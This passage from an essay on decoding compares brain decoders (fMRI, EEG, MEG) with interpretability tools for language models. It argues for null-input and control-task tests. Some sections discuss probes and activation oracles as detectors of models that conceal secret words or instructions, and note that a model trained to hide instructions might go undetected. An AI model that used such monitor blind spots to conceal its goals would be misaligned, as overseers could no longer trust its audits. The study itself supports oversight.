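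Later stages of vision rearrange the information so that categories are easier to separate. Neuroscientists sometimes call information "explicit" if a single neuron further along could read it by adding up its inputs with suitable weights. A linear classifier performs the same kind of sum. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold:

choose "cat" if *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … > threshold

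By using a classifier this simple, neuroscientists hoped to find only information that the brain itself could easily read.

### The decoder's dictum

Many went further and treated a linear classifier's success as evidence of what an area represents. Ritchie and colleagues call this principle the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence about what those patterns represent. The article lists six papers from 2005 to 2014, several by pioneers of the method, that state or imply it. Because such papers rarely argue for the dictum, Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning themselves:

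1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart from brain activity, the activity carries information about the difference.
2. If a group of neurons represents something, there must be some way to decode it. Otherwise the rest of the brain could not read it either.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about the things that reliably cause it, in a format the system can use.
4. A linear classifier is similar enough to the brain's own way of reading its signals that the brain can probably read whatever the classifier can.
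5. So if a linear classifier can decode something from the activity, the activity probably represents it.

Ritchie and colleagues reject the comparison between a linear classifier and the brain. They do not dispute the claims about information and decodability, and they accept for the sake of argument that information can determine what a state represents.

Most neuroscientists had already rejected the comparison for nonlinear classifiers, which can combine measurements in much more complicated ways. Kamitani and Tong warned in 2005 that the results of such methods might reflect the algorithm more than the neurons. Naselaris and colleagues later added that a powerful enough nonlinear classifier could decode almost any feature that an area carries implicitly. For example, it could probably detect faces from recordings of the retina.

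According to Ritchie and colleagues, linear classifiers have the same fault. They are "informationally greedy", meaning that training settles on any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain computes it. Many different sums may work, and psychologists have found that linear models can predict well even with more or less arbitrary weights. A classifier's success is therefore weak evidence of which weights the brain uses, even if neurons also add up their inputs.

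### Orientation, motion and faces

The evidence comes from parts of the visual system whose functions were already known from other methods. The primary visual cortex, V1, contains neurons that respond to lines of particular orientations. Neurons with the same preference sit together in columns. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (Roth, Kay and Merriam, 2022) gives the width of these columns in humans as about 0.7 to 0.8 millimetres. Standard fMRI divides the brain into voxels, cubes about two millimetres on a side. Each voxel covers columns for many orientations, so it should respond about equally to all of them. But classifiers can decode the tilt of a striped pattern from fMRI of V1, and for years neuroscientists were unsure why.

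One explanation was that a voxel might, by chance, contain slightly more columns for one orientation than for others, and a classifier could add up these imbalances over many voxels. In *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011) favoured a different explanation, after finding that orientation preferences also change gradually across V1, on a scale large enough for fMRI to detect. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013) disputed that decoding depends on such maps in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*.

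Another explanation involves the edge of the image. Experimenters usually show stripes inside a round window, and where the window cuts them off, the image contains a different mix of orientations, which changes with the tilt of the stripes. A voxel that covers the edge could therefore respond differently to different tilts even if its neurons had no overall preference for any orientation.

Roth and colleagues tested this with recordings from eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They fitted two encoding models to every voxel. One included orientation preferences, and the other omitted them but could still reproduce the edge effect. Averaged over all voxels, the two models predicted the responses about equally well. In the voxels with the clearest signals, the model with orientation preferences predicted better, and the preferences it found formed a smooth map across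 V1. The coarse map is therefore real, but the earlier methods had mostly detected the edge effect.

Nobody doubted that V1 represents orientation. The classifiers supported this true conclusion, but they relied largely on a signal that had little to do with how V1 represents orientation. In a less understood area, scientists would have had no independent way to check the conclusion.

For motion, decoding gave a misleading comparison between brain areas. In monkeys, about 85 percent of neurons in area MT, also called V5, respond selectively to the direction of movement, compared with 20 to 30 percent in V1, according to Wang, Merriam and colleagues (2014) in *Motion Direction Biases and Decoding in Human Visual Cortex*, so one would expect decoding to work better in V5. In *The Coding of Color, Motion, and Their Conjunction*, Seymour, Clifford and colleagues (2009) showed volunteers red or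 green dots that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise, and trained classifiers on the volunteers' fMRI data. Ritchie and colleagues report that the accuracy for motion was 86 percent in V1 and only 65 percent in V5/MT+, the corresponding human region. Ranking the areas by accuracy would wrongly suggest that V1 was the specialist in motion, a conclusion that Seymour and colleagues avoided.

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason why studies repeatedly got this result. Their five volunteers watched dots drift in one direction inside a window. In V1 and two neighbouring areas, activity was strongest near the edge where the movement began and weakened with distance from it. When the dots changed direction, the strongest activity shifted to a different edge, and a classifier could learn the direction from that shift. They found no such effect in MT+. They concluded that motion decoding with fMRI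 has "little or no dependence" on how motion-selective neurons are organised. Their explanation may not account for the figures of 86 and 65 percent, since dots that circle a central point have no edge where the movement begins.

Classifiers can also miss information that an area does represent. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System*, compared fMRI with recordings from individual neurons in the face patches, a group of small areas in the monkey brain that respond to faces. Classifiers could determine a face's viewing angle from fMRI, and the recordings showed that neurons also carried this information. The classifiers could not determine whose face it was, although neurons in the patches nearest the front of the brain carried this information very strongly. In one patch, the neurons carried both angle and identity, but fMRI revealed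 only the angle. The researchers' explanation is that neurons that respond to the same identity do not cluster closely, so their signals largely cancel out within a voxel.

### Why higher accuracy is not enough

A defender of the dictum could restrict it to the areas where decoding works best. For example, classifiers can recover an object's category from early visual areas, but they do much better with the inferior temporal cortex, which other evidence also links to object recognition. Ritchie and colleagues answer that decoding may work best in an area because of something the brain doesn't use, as with motion in V1. The restriction would also treat poor decoding as evidence against representation, an inference that fails in the face patches.

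Pohl and colleagues give a statistical reason to distrust such comparisons. A decoder's score sets only a lower limit on how sensitive the activity is to the decoded variable. Even if one decoder predicts ripeness better than another predicts colour, the activity may carry more information about colour, and the colour decoder may just be worse at extracting it.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that predicting people's behaviour from decoded information does not show that a brain area represents that information, because the area can carry information that only correlates with the information driving the behaviour. They propose a stricter test based on the structure of people's judgments. Psychologists have long modelled judgments with a "psychological space", in which each object is a point and similar objects lie close together. Researchers can build one such space from people's similarity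 ratings and another from patterns of brain activity, then check whether the two have the same structure.

Sha and colleagues did this with pictures of living and non-living things. In the brain activity that matched people's ratings, the pictures fell along a continuum from inanimate to animate, with no sharp division between two groups. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues used reaction times instead. They trained a classifier to separate two categories and measured how far each pattern of activity lay from the boundary between them. People responded faster to objects whose patterns lay further from the boundary, as predicted by signal detection theory, a standard account of how people make perceptual decisions.

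These results are better evidence than an accuracy score because people's judgments depend on how the brain uses its own signals. A greedy classifier might separate animals from tools using the edge of the picture, but there would be no reason to expect distance along that signal to predict how quickly anyone recognises an animal. Ritchie and colleagues say that such studies are a promising approach but do not yet establish what the brain represents.

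### Probes and control tasks

Researchers who train probes on language models had a similar debate. Probes could recover parts of speech, the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree and many other properties from activations, but it was unclear how much of the grammar the target model had computed and how much the probe had learned from its labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang argued in 2019 that researchers need a control task to tell the difference, as recounted in *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026).

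In a control task, each word gets an arbitrary label. "Cat" might always be type 7 and "run" type 3. The target model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised each word's label. If the probe does about as well on these labels as on parts of speech, its success with parts of speech is weak evidence that the model represents them. Researchers can then choose a simpler probe that fails the control task.

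Even a simple probe may predict a word's grammatical category by identifying the word, since many words nearly always belong to the same category. Shen and colleagues address this with an encoding model that predicts activations from several kinds of features at once. They remove one kind at a time and measure how much worse the predictions become. If the activations carried grammar only through the identity of the words, removing the grammatical features would make no difference. But removing either the grammatical or the vocabulary features made the predictions worse. Shen and colleagues also warn against comparing probe accuracies. In one speech model, probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, but these figures do not show that the speaker has more influence on the activations.

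In a case Yetman discusses, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using activations from the language model LLaMA. The probes did well on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. They had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training examples. Yetman argues that the activations still carry information about truth, if only indirectly. But a developer who wanted a lie detector couldn't rely on these probes, because they fail on negated statements.

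Yetman defends small probes by comparing decoding to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, then you could too, whereas a clever friend's success would not show this. Likewise, a large language model should be able to use anything that a small linear probe can find. This is a good argument about what the model's later layers could have learned to do. But their weights are already fixed, and training did not reward them for using a feature that did not help to predict text. For information to count as represented, Yetman therefore requires that the system act on it and that the state carrying it help to cause the behaviour, as well as that it be decodable.

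### Counting vowels

A decoder can report something that the target model never computed. Suppose a target model has just read one of eight words, and nothing in its task depends on spelling. Two of the words have one vowel (cat, dog), two have two (paper, river), two have three (banana, potato) and two have four (queue, avocado). The activation identifies the word. If someone asks a verbalizer how many vowels the word has, the verbalizer can recognise "avocado" from the activation, count the vowels itself and answer "four". It could be right every time, although the target model never counted vowels.

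The formulas from Pohl and colleagues make the problem precise. We can compare this model with another whose activation carries only the number of vowels, again with one bit of random variation. There are four equally common vowel counts, so the uncertainty about the count is 2 bits, and both activations remove all of it.

| | Activation carries the word | Activation carries only the count |
|---|---|---|
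| Sensitivity to vowel count | 2 / 2 = 1 | 2 / 2 = 1 |
| Specificity to vowel count | 2 / 4 = 0.5 | 2 / 3 = 0.67 |
| Invariance to the word | 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 | 1 − 0/1 = 1 |

A perfect decoder score reflects only the top row, where the two models are identical. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to compare words with the same number of vowels. In the first model, "cat" and "dog" produce different activations, while in the second their activations differ only by the random variation.

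A linear probe could also get all eight words right. An activation in the largest GPT-2 has 1,600 numbers, so some weighted sum of them will give the correct count for each of the eight words, as long as the eight activations are linearly independent. The probe could fit eight random numbers just as easily, as a control task would show, and it would probably fail on a new word such as "umbrella".

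Neither check works for a verbalizer. It learned about spelling before it was given any activations, so it can count the vowels in "umbrella" as well as in "cat". Kriegeskorte and Douglas rightly require a cat-and-dog decoder to be tested on new examples, but that test is much less informative here. A verbalizer can pass it by applying the vowel-counting rule itself, even if the target model never did.

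A control task for verbalizers would need questions with answers that follow from the content of the activation but that the target model had no reason to work out. If a verbalizer answered these questions as accurately as questions about the user's intentions, its accuracy on the questions about intentions would not show that the target model had drawn any conclusion about them. The two sets of questions would have to be equally difficult, since some questions are harder than others for language models for reasons unrelated to the activation.

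### Reading activations with a copy of the model

By the standards that neuroscientists apply to brain decoders, a verbalizer is far too powerful, because it passes the activation through dozens of nonlinear layers. Suppose researchers copy an activation from layer 24 of a 48-layer target model. Only layers 25 to 48 of the target can process it, but a verbalizer of the same size can pass it through almost all of its 48 layers. The verbalizer can then do further work as it writes, because each new word can build on the words before it. It could therefore untangle information that the target's later layers could never have used, much as a nonlinear classifier might detect faces from retinal activity.

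Neuroscientists distrust nonlinear classifiers because they bear so little resemblance to the brain's own readout. Neuroscientists can't decode a volunteer's visual cortex with a second copy of the volunteer's brain, but interpretability researchers can do something close to this with a model. In Patchscopes and SelfIE, a model can decode its own activations without further training, so the decoder has the same weights as the target and hasn't been fitted to a set of labels. If the decoder extracts some information, that information must be in a format that at least part of the target model can read, whereas a classifier trained on fMRI may extract information that the brain can't read.

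The comparison is weaker than it seems because most verbalizers receive the activation at or near the first layer, where a word's embedding (the starting list of numbers for that word) would normally go. In the target, layer 25 reads the activation from layer 24, but in the verbalizer the earliest layers have to read it, even though they normally receive lists that have had little or no processing. A rough equivalent in neuroscience would be connecting a late visual area to the optic nerve. The method probably works at all because each layer adds to the previous list without overwriting it, so activations from different layers partly share a format.

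Further training makes a verbalizer better at reading this unusual input, but also less like the target. Activation oracles, for example, learn from questions with known answers. Like training a classifier, this rewards using anything in the activation that helps predict the answer, whether or not the target's later layers respond to it.

Patchscopes lets researchers get closer to the target's own readout by copying the activation into the layer it came from, so that layer 25 reads it just as in the original run. But the surrounding text is still different, and it affects how much the attention mechanism takes from each position. A prompt written to elicit the activation's content may therefore lead later layers to retrieve information that had no effect in the original conversation.

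Even a decoder that was a perfect copy of the target model would not solve the problem with the vowels. The target can count vowels when prompted to, so its copy can too. The more closely the decoder resembles the target, the better the evidence that the target *could* use what the decoder finds. But the resemblance doesn't help show whether the target inferred it, because the copy can infer anything that the target could have inferred but didn't.

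Pohl and colleagues distinguish two ways of thinking about a decoder, which helps to settle how much its power matters. If researchers want to measure how much information a state carries, a powerful decoder helps, as long as it does not just memorise its training data. A trained verbalizer is suitable for this if its answers depend on the activation. If researchers want to model how a system reads its own states, the decoder has to resemble the system. A copy of the target model with no further training, reading the activation at its original layer, comes closest. Its success is reasonable evidence that the target can use the information, but to show that the target did use it, researchers have to intervene on the target.

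### When a decoder finds nothing

As with the face patches, a failure to decode something from a language model does not show that the information is absent. Yetman extends the scavenger hunt to make this point: an adult may be able to follow clues that defeat a child. Suppose two of the numbers in an activation are each 0 or 1, and the feature of interest is whether they differ. A linear probe that chooses "different" when *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ exceeds a threshold *t* would need all of the following:

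*w*₁ > *t*, *w*₂ > *t*, 0 ≤ *t*, *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

The first two conditions imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, the sum is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition. The best linear probe therefore gets only three of the four combinations right, even though the activation determines the answer and a small nonlinear network could compute it.

A verbalizer can handle such combinations, but it can miss information for other reasons. Its training may never have rewarded it for mentioning the subject. A description of a few sentences must also omit most of what an activation contains, and some of that may be impossible to describe briefly in words.

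If every probe that researchers try fails to find some information, Yetman considers this strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the same decoders succeed when researchers know that the information is present. Suppose a verbalizer reports a secret instruction in 95 of 100 conversations where the model is following one, and never reports one that isn't there. The verbalizer is then 20 times less likely to report nothing when there is an instruction than when there isn't, so a report of nothing divides the odds of an instruction by 20. This calculation applies to a new conversation only if the model encodes its instruction in a similar format there. A verbalizer tested on instructions from ordinary prompts might miss far more than 5 percent of the instructions that a model learned during training to hide.

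## How much of a decoded sentence is the decoder's own guess

A decoder that writes sentences produces fluent text of normal length even when the measurement contains little information. It fills in the missing content using its language prior, which is its estimate, before it receives any measurement, of which words people are likely to write. Neuroscientists have had to measure how much of a decoder's score comes from this prior, because some published decoders turned out to use almost nothing else.

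### Decoding a story from fMRI

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin described a decoder that turns fMRI recordings of a person listening to a story into continuous text. Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, explain how it works:

1. The researchers record one person listening to many hours of stories. They run the same stories through a language model and fit an encoding model, which predicts each voxel's response from the language model's activations.
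2. To decode a new recording, GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, takes the text decoded so far and proposes words that might come next.
3. The encoding model predicts the brain response to each of the extended texts. The decoder compares these predictions with the recording, keeps the few texts that fit best and returns to step 2.

This search is a practical way of applying Bayes' rule:

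P(text | brain) ∝ P(brain | text) × P(text)

The encoding model estimates P(brain | text), and the language model supplies P(text), the prior.

The output depends on the recordings. Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* that the decoder works only for the person whose recordings trained it. It also failed when participants named animals or told themselves a different story while listening. The language model was the same throughout, so it can't explain the successes by itself.

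The researchers also had the language model write text without any brain data, to find out how much the recordings add. This is a null-input control, in which a decoder runs on noise, shuffled measurements or nothing. Antonello and colleagues report that a decoder of the 2023 design scored 16 standard deviations above this baseline on average. But *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones, 2025) lists the 2023 results as raw scores, and the difference looks much smaller. On BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning and gives a perfect match a 1, the decoded text scored 0.81 and the baseline 0.79. On BLEU-1, which is roughly the share of output words that also occur in the true text, the scores were 0.24 and 0.19.

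These figures are compatible because texts written without brain data all score about the same when averaged over a whole story. A large number of standard deviations shows only that the effect is not due to luck, as with the z-scores that Yarkoni objected to.

### A fluent wrong sentence

Suppose a volunteer hears "She put her keys in the freezer". After "She put her keys in the", the language model gives "drawer" a probability of 30 percent and "freezer" a probability of 0.1 percent. The recording is 20 times more probable if the word was "freezer". If these are the only two candidates, the calculation is:

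| Word | Prior | Relative fit to the recording | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawer | 0.300 | 1 | 0.300 | 94% |
| freezer | 0.001 | 20 | 0.020 | 6% |

The decoder writes "She put her keys in the drawer", and nothing in the sentence shows that the last word is a guess. The recording was evidence against "drawer", lowering its probability from 99.7 to 94 percent. For the decoder to write "freezer" instead, the recording would have to favour that word by more than 300 to 1.

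In the 2023 decoder, the prior affects the output mainly through the words that the language model proposes. The decoder cannot choose a word that the model never proposes, however well that word fits the recording. If the model draws 20 proposals at random, a word with a probability of 0.1 percent has only a 2 percent chance of being among them.

The decoder should use a prior. People put their keys in drawers more often than in freezers, so favoring the likelier sentence reduces errors over many sentences. But the prior does the most harm when the true content is unusual, which is the kind of content an auditor of a language model most wants to find.

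The recording's contribution to a particular text can be measured in bits:

contribution = log₂ [P(text | brain) / P(text)]

Here it is about +4.2 bits for "freezer" and −0.1 for "drawer". This is simple to calculate when the language model is a separate part that can run alone. Many newer decoders are instead a single network trained to go straight from recordings to text, so there is no separate prior to inspect. Researchers can still estimate the prior by giving the decoder a null input.

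### EEG-to-text models on random noise

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, did this for a well-known family of EEG decoders. The recordings came from volunteers reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. For each word, a network converted 840 features of the EEG into a form that a language model called BART could take as input, and BART wrote the sentence. Jo and colleagues replaced the EEG with random numbers during training, testing or both. They also compared two ways of testing. In one, the model wrote the sentence by itself. In the other, known as teacher forcing, it received the correct previous words before predicting each new one. These are the BLEU-1 scores, in percent:

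| Trained on | Tested on | Model writes alone | Model receives correct previous words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| noise | noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

The model did no better with EEG than with noise, and a model that never received EEG scored highest. Jo and colleagues also tried two other language models, Pegasus and T5. T5 did best when they trained and tested it on EEG, but only by 0.5 to 1.2 points, which could be a slight effect of the EEG or chance.

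Earlier studies had tested their models with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous words as it predicts each new one. Jo and colleagues say that this raised scores at least threefold, although for BLEU-1 the factor ranged from about 2.6 for T5 to 4.5 for Pegasus. A language model given "neither is it a" can often guess the next word without any EEG. A person who needs a speech prosthesis can't supply the correct previous words, because the prosthesis is supposed to find them. Without teacher forcing, the models often began with "He was", whatever the volunteer had read. For a lukewarm film review, one model trained and tested on EEG wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

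These results show that these models had learned to write typical sentences from the training texts and barely used the recordings. They leave open whether EEG contains information about language.

### How much the recording adds

Ye, Ai and colleagues (2023), in *BrainLLM*, built a decoder that closely resembles a verbalizer. A small network converts an fMRI recording into vectors, which go into the prompt of the language model Llama 2 after the text the volunteer already heard or read. Llama 2 then writes the next few words. As a control, Ye and colleagues shuffled the recordings among the passages. One advantage of a shuffled recording over random numbers as a null input is that it is still a genuine brain recording, so the decoder can't fail just because the input looks strange.

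In one example, the text so far was "A wall is a". With the right recording, the decoder continued with "structure that defines and sometimes protects an area", almost exactly what the volunteer had read. With a shuffled recording, it wrote "vertical structure made of stone, brick or concrete". Both are good definitions of a wall, so a reader who saw only one could not tell whether the decoder had used the right recording.

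Using the right recording instead of a shuffled one raised the BLEU-1 score on all three datasets, from 0.167 to 0.190, from 0.327 to 0.343 and from 0.127 to 0.138, so the shuffled recordings achieved 88 to 95 percent of the full score. Ye and colleagues also measured how often the right recording gave the true continuation a higher probability than a shuffled one did. This "win rate" was 65, 67 and 79 percent on the three datasets, where 50 percent would mean no effect. People who compared pairs of outputs from one dataset preferred the real decoder in 48 percent of judgments and the control in 39 percent, and found the rest hard to distinguish.

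The win rate was higher for text to which the language model assigned lower probability, although the correlation was weak (0.08 to 0.15). The win rate also rose on all three datasets when the decoder received no previous text, even though the output became less accurate. In both cases the language model's prior is less helpful, so the recording matters more.

Jayalath and colleagues show the same trade-off within one system. They recorded a volunteer's brain activity with MEG during 50 hours of Sherlock Holmes audiobooks and trained a network to identify each word from a list of 250. They then added language models in stages, first to choose a plausible sequence and then to fill in words missing from the list. At every stage they also ran the system on noise with the same mean and spread as the recordings. The BLEU-1 scores were:

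| Stage | Noise | MEG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-matching word at each position | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Language model chooses a plausible sequence | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Language model also fills in missing words | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Language model fills them in after seeing the whole sentence | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The language models more than doubled the system's score on noise. They raised its score on real brain data by less, so the part of the score that depends on the brain became smaller. The system still clearly beats its noise baseline, which earlier non-invasive electrical and magnetic decoders had failed to do.

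A decoder's margin over chance depends on how chance is measured. Jayalath and colleagues report that their MEG system's best BLEU-1 score is 0.18 above chance, compared with 0.05 for the 2023 fMRI decoder. But they measured chance by picking words at random, while the fMRI team used text that a language model generated without brain data. When the baseline is noise passed through the same language models, the MEG system's advantage is about 0.10. That is still twice the fMRI figure, although the recordings and stories were different.

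### Why similarity scores stay high

A decoded sentence can share many words with the original but none of its content. Suppose a volunteer hears "the man walked to the house with a bag" and the decoder writes "the dog ran to the river with a stick". Five of the nine words match, so BLEU-1 is 0.56, but every noun and verb is wrong. A decoder can therefore score well if it has learned only which words are common and what kind of sentence to expect.

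BERTScore has a different problem. It uses a language model to represent the words of two texts as vectors, then measures how closely the vectors align. Even unrelated English words have fairly similar vectors, so the scale does not begin at zero in practice. Words that Jayalath and colleagues picked at random from the story's vocabulary scored 0.77. Their simplest decoder scored 0.74 on both MEG and noise, although its word error rate was 90 percent on MEG and 100 percent on noise. The word error rate is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to correct the output, divided by the number of true words, so it can exceed 100 percent if the output is too long.

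Using BERTScore without a noise baseline can rank decoders in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues list results for three methods on the same 172 held-out sentences from the Sherlock Holmes recordings. Brain2Semantics2Text aims at the meaning of a whole sentence, BrainECHO first reconstructs the sound, and the method from *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) identifies individual words. The second-to-last column of the table gives the difference between the MEG and noise scores divided by the largest possible difference, which is 1 minus the noise score.

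| Method | BERTScore on MEG | BERTScore on noise | Share of possible gain | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain2Semantics2Text | 0.830 | 0.819 | 6% | 192.5% |
| BrainECHO | 0.828 | 0.825 | 2% | 101.8% |
| Word-by-word method | 0.820 | 0.794 | 13% | 87.1% |

The method with the lowest BERTScore gains the most from brain data. Unlike the other two, it also receives the timing of each word, so the methods differ in more than their algorithms.

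Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, tried to fix problems with both the data and the scoring. They first tested eight models on the reading data that Jo and colleagues had used, and again found no statistical difference between EEG and noise. They suspected that EEG patterns change too much from day to day for a model to learn from a single reading, so they recorded people silently recalling the same sentences 4 or 16 times over several days. Instead of text, their models produced a vector from the EEG, which was scored by its correlation with a language model's vector for the sentence. The eight models scored 9 to 17 percent on EEG and 1 to 7 percent on noise.

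This evidence is weaker than it appears. For all eight models, the noise score on the new dataset matches the noise score on the old one to two decimal places. Separate runs on different sentences would hardly ever agree so exactly, so the researchers probably reused the old baseline. If so, part of the gap could come from the change of sentences. Training and test recordings also came from different sessions with the same person, and people repeated the same sentences across sessions. A model could therefore do well by recognising a familiar sentence, even if it couldn't decode a new one.

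### Realistic pictures from shuffled brain data

A prior can also come from the examples used to train the decoder. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examines two systems that turn fMRI recordings into pictures of what a volunteer was looking at. Each system first predicts features of the picture from the recording, then gives them to a powerful image generator. The results look impressive, but one system's developers had generated five pictures for each recording and shown the one most similar to what the volunteer saw.

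Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the values of every voxel separately across the test images, which destroys any connection between the recording and the picture. With the same best-of-five selection, they still obtained convincing pictures, mainly because the dataset contained only about 40 kinds of image, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and the same kinds appeared in training and testing. A system that picked at random from 40 equally common kinds would be correct at least once in five attempts 12 percent of the time, which would provide enough correct examples for a figure in a paper.

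The mathematics of the first step explains why the outputs stay so close to the training examples. When a standard linear decoder predicts the features of a picture, its output is always a weighted sum of the features of the *N* training pictures:

predicted features = *m*₁*y*₁ + *m*₂*y*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*y*ₙ

Each *y* is the list of features for one training picture, and the recording determines only the weights *m*. If all the training pictures belong to a few groups, so will the predictions. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". When they removed all the pictures of one kind from training, the decoder often never identified that kind correctly. It still did better than chance on a popular test of whether a prediction is closer to the true picture than to one other picture. A prediction of "snow" might be closer to a skier than to a giraffe even if the decoder can't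 identify skiing.

Decoders can avoid this collapse. An early decoder by Miyawaki and colleagues learned to predict the contrast of small image patches separately. Its training set had only 400 random patterns on a 10-by-10 grid, but it could reconstruct letters and crosses that were not in that set. In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, predictions for new kinds of image improved as the training examples became more diverse.

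Best-of-several selection also occurs in research on verbalizers. Li and colleagues describe the usual test for Patchscopes, which inserts an activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counts the method as correct if any output contains the answer. If there were 32 independent outputs, each with a 3 percent chance of containing the answer by luck, the test would count the method as correct 62 percent of the time even if it had no information from the activation. Real outputs are not independent, so the true figure can only be found by running null inputs through the same test.

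### Mind captioning

*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) used a decoder designed to make it harder for the text generator to supply the content. Six volunteers watched short videos during fMRI. From each recording, a linear decoder predicted the features that a language model computes for the video's caption. The method then searched for a sentence whose features matched the prediction. It started from a meaningless placeholder, and a second language model repeatedly suggested words to replace or insert. The method kept a suggestion only if it brought the sentence's features closer to those decoded from the brain. After 100 rounds, the descriptions identified the right video among 100 about half the time.

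The second language model could still have imposed ordinary English word order on a loose collection of ideas. To test this, Horikawa shuffled the words of each finished description and compared the features of the original and shuffled versions with the decoded features. The original matched better than every version with all the words shuffled, and it ranked in the top 0.001 percent when only the nouns changed places. So the decoded features themselves distinguished "a bird eats a snake" from "a snake eats a bird", and the word order did not come from the second language model alone.

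But the decoded features also depend on the text used to train the decoder. Horikawa's linear decoder learned from real captions, so its predictions are weighted sums of the features of grammatical English sentences, as in Shirakawa and colleagues' equation. Such a sum could favour a typical word order even if the volunteer's brain activity contained only the ideas of a bird, a snake and eating. In another of Horikawa's experiments, the decoder was trained on captions with shuffled words and produced relevant words in an incoherent order from the same brain recordings. He takes this as a sign that the training text shapes the output, and calls the method an "interpretive interface" rather than a literal reconstruction of mental content.

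Features decoded from shuffled recordings would be a useful comparison. If they favoured a sensible word order as strongly as features from the real recordings, the order would not be evidence about the brain. Horikawa suggests showing volunteers contrasting or unusual scenes, such as a man biting a dog. A decoder that relies on typical scenes would describe this as a dog biting a man.

### Null inputs for verbalizers

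Verbalizers have the same weakness, and they rarely decline to answer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, gave several of them activations from Llama-3.1-8B and asked about the model's input text. Patchscopes answered 99 percent of the questions but scored 0.018 out of 1 for getting the gist right. Activation oracles answered 99.9 percent and scored 0.38. Zhao and colleagues list the verbalizer's language prior as one possible cause of such errors. Oracles also give no confidence estimates, as Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, so an auditor gets no warning that an answer may be wrong.

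The controls from brain decoding carry over directly. In each case, the researcher keeps the question and the scoring the same and changes only the activation:

| Control | What the verbalizer receives | What its score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random numbers with the same mean and spread as real activations | Answers that need no activation |
| Average | The mean of activations from many texts | Answers that suit a typical text |
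| Shuffled | A real activation from another, randomly chosen text | Answers that suit the whole test set |
| Wrong context | A real activation from a similar text without the property in question | Answers that follow from the topic or format |

Noise is the easiest baseline to produce but may be too easy to beat. A verbalizer trained on real activations might write nonsense when given random numbers, which would make any real activation seem informative. Jo and colleagues dealt with this by also training models on noise from the start. Training a verbalizer on shuffled pairs of activations and answers would show how well it can do from the questions alone.

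One published control uses activations from the wrong source. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests several fine-tuned models, each of which has a particular word that a verbalizer should find. The verbalizers described how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and the researchers counted how often each word appeared in descriptions of the wrong models. Most words rarely did, but for models based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40 percent of the cases where it was wrong. Without this control, "book" would have looked like one of the method's successes. Even if the verbalizer had mentioned "book" every time it was right, the likelihood ratio would be only 100 / 40 = 2.5.

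Other studies have checked parts of the problem. Zhao and colleagues measured how often their verbalizer gave identical outputs for different activations, which would expose a decoder that always begins with "He was". This happened in at most 0.4 percent of cases, so the output varies with the activation, although it could still be wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests whether answers depend on information specific to the activation or only on surface patterns in the tokens. *Activation Oracles* trains its oracle partly to predict the text before or after an activation, with no overlap between the input and the target. This prevents the oracle from just copying the input, but it is not a null-input control, since common continuations are easy to guess.

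Balanced questions can replace a null input. If half the correct answers are "yes", an oracle that ignores the activation will be right half the time, as long as the wording doesn't hint at the answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also reports such results for an activation oracle on kinds of question it had not seen in training. The oracle was right 92.5 percent of the time about the language of a text and 84.1 percent about singular and plural, where chance was 50 percent, so oracles do read activations. Open-ended questions are the main reason to use a verbalizer, but they are harder to test this way because they have no obvious chance level.

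If the auditor can list the possible answers, the contribution formula from brain decoding provides a better score. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp tested four oracles on models that conceal a secret word. Measuring the probability that an oracle gives to each candidate word was more accurate than any of their other methods. An auditor could go further and compare this with the probability under a null activation:

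contribution = log₂ [P(answer | activation, question) / P(answer | null activation, question)]

A word like "book", which the verbalizer tends to produce anyway, would need a much higher probability than other words to count as a finding.

### False details in a correct description

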